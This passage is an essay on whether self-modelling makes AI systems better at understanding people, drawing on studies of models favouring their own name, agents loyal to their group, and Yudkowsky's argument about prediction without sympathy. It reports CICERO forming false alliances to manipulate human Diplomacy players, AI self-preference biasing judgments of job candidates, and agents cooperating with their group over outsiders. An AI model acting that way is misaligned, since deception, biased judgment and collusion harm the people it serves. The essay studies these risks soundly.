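Lehr and colleagues used this confusion to study what happens when a model acquires an identity. They gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to follow each word with one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over its rivals' in 90% to 98% of its answers. Through the programming interface, it had no clear preference until the team told it that it was ChatGPT. It then favoured GPT more than 90% of the time. When they told it that it was Gemini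 or Claude, it favoured GPT less than 1% of the time. Other models mostly showed the same pattern, and a model even preferred a fictional AI called Kingo when told that it was Kingo.

These preferences also affected how models judged job candidates and AI technologies. Models may have learned this from people, who tend to think well of themselves and write accordingly. But if giving a model a clearer identity makes it favour that identity, self-awareness could make it less fair to everyone else.

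A model that favoured its own kind might cooperate well with its copies and badly with people. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) discusses an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents seemed to sacrifice their own chances of success to benefit their group. It also discusses whether the agents valued helping one another for its own sake or only as a means to other goals. Either way, agents loyal to their group would not necessarily be loyal to people outside it.

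Cooperation can also emerge without any sense of self. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami's model of a public goods game, in which artificial agents lowered the threshold for cooperation by mimicking the other players.

### A different kind of mind

Most of these experiments paired agents of similar design, but an AI system that used itself as a model for people would have to allow for how much they differ from it. A system that can stop for a week and resume as if nothing had happened might conclude from its own case that a patient wouldn't mind waiting a week for her test results. A system that had never introspected, but had read thousands of patients' accounts, would probably make a better guess.

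Graziano acknowledges part of this problem, writing that artificial systems with different kinds of attention might need different self-models and might not describe themselves as conscious in the way people do. In Farrell's experiment, a schema hardly helped a network judge the attention of another network that had no schema, so self-modelling might do little to help a system understand minds unlike its own.

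In his 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated understanding from sympathy. In his view, people use their own brains to predict others and have also evolved to share one another's feelings. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would not need to share those feelings. It could study people as it would any other complicated system, and predict their suffering without being moved by it. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly argues that consciousness may serve a useful function in humans without being the only way to serve it.

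If Yudkowsky is right, a self-model that improved an AI system's predictions could simply make it more effective at whatever it was trying to do. Carauleanu and colleagues cite CICERO, an AI that Meta designed to play the board game Diplomacy cooperatively but that formed false alliances to manipulate human players.

Defenders of self-aware AI can reply that a machine needs a starting point for modeling an unfamiliar agent. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) proposes that a machine with no evidence about another agent should simulate it using its own thinking process, then update the model as it gains experience. This makes sense for a robot that meets an unfamiliar machine built like itself. But a language model has already learned about people from text, so it rarely has to use itself as a model for them.

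A better reply is that training on human text may make a language model resemble people more than Yudkowsky's paperclip maker would. The model learns to produce what people would say when they are afraid, jealous or sorry, and it might do so partly by developing internal states that work like theirs. It could then use its own states as a rough guide to other people's. However, a model can describe grief without having anything that works like grief, and Ackerman's containers game produced no evidence that models learn about others by looking inward.

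Resembling people could also give models human failings. If models did learn self-preference from people, they may have learned spite and deceit in the same way. If engineers built the resemblance deliberately, they could choose which human traits to copy. For example, Carauleanu and colleagues suggest increasing the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and how it represents its user's. This aims at concern for users more directly than self-awareness does. But the model would still have to distinguish the two sets of preferences, or it might treat its own as the user's.

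Self-modelling may do more to help people understand AI than to help AI understand people. If it made a system's behaviour more regular, people could predict the system more easily, even if it understood them no better. So far, though, the networks that became more predictable did so only to other networks, in games that didn't reward deception. A useful next experiment would test whether people can predict a self-modelling system better than an otherwise identical system that doesn't model itself, including when the system could gain by misleading them.
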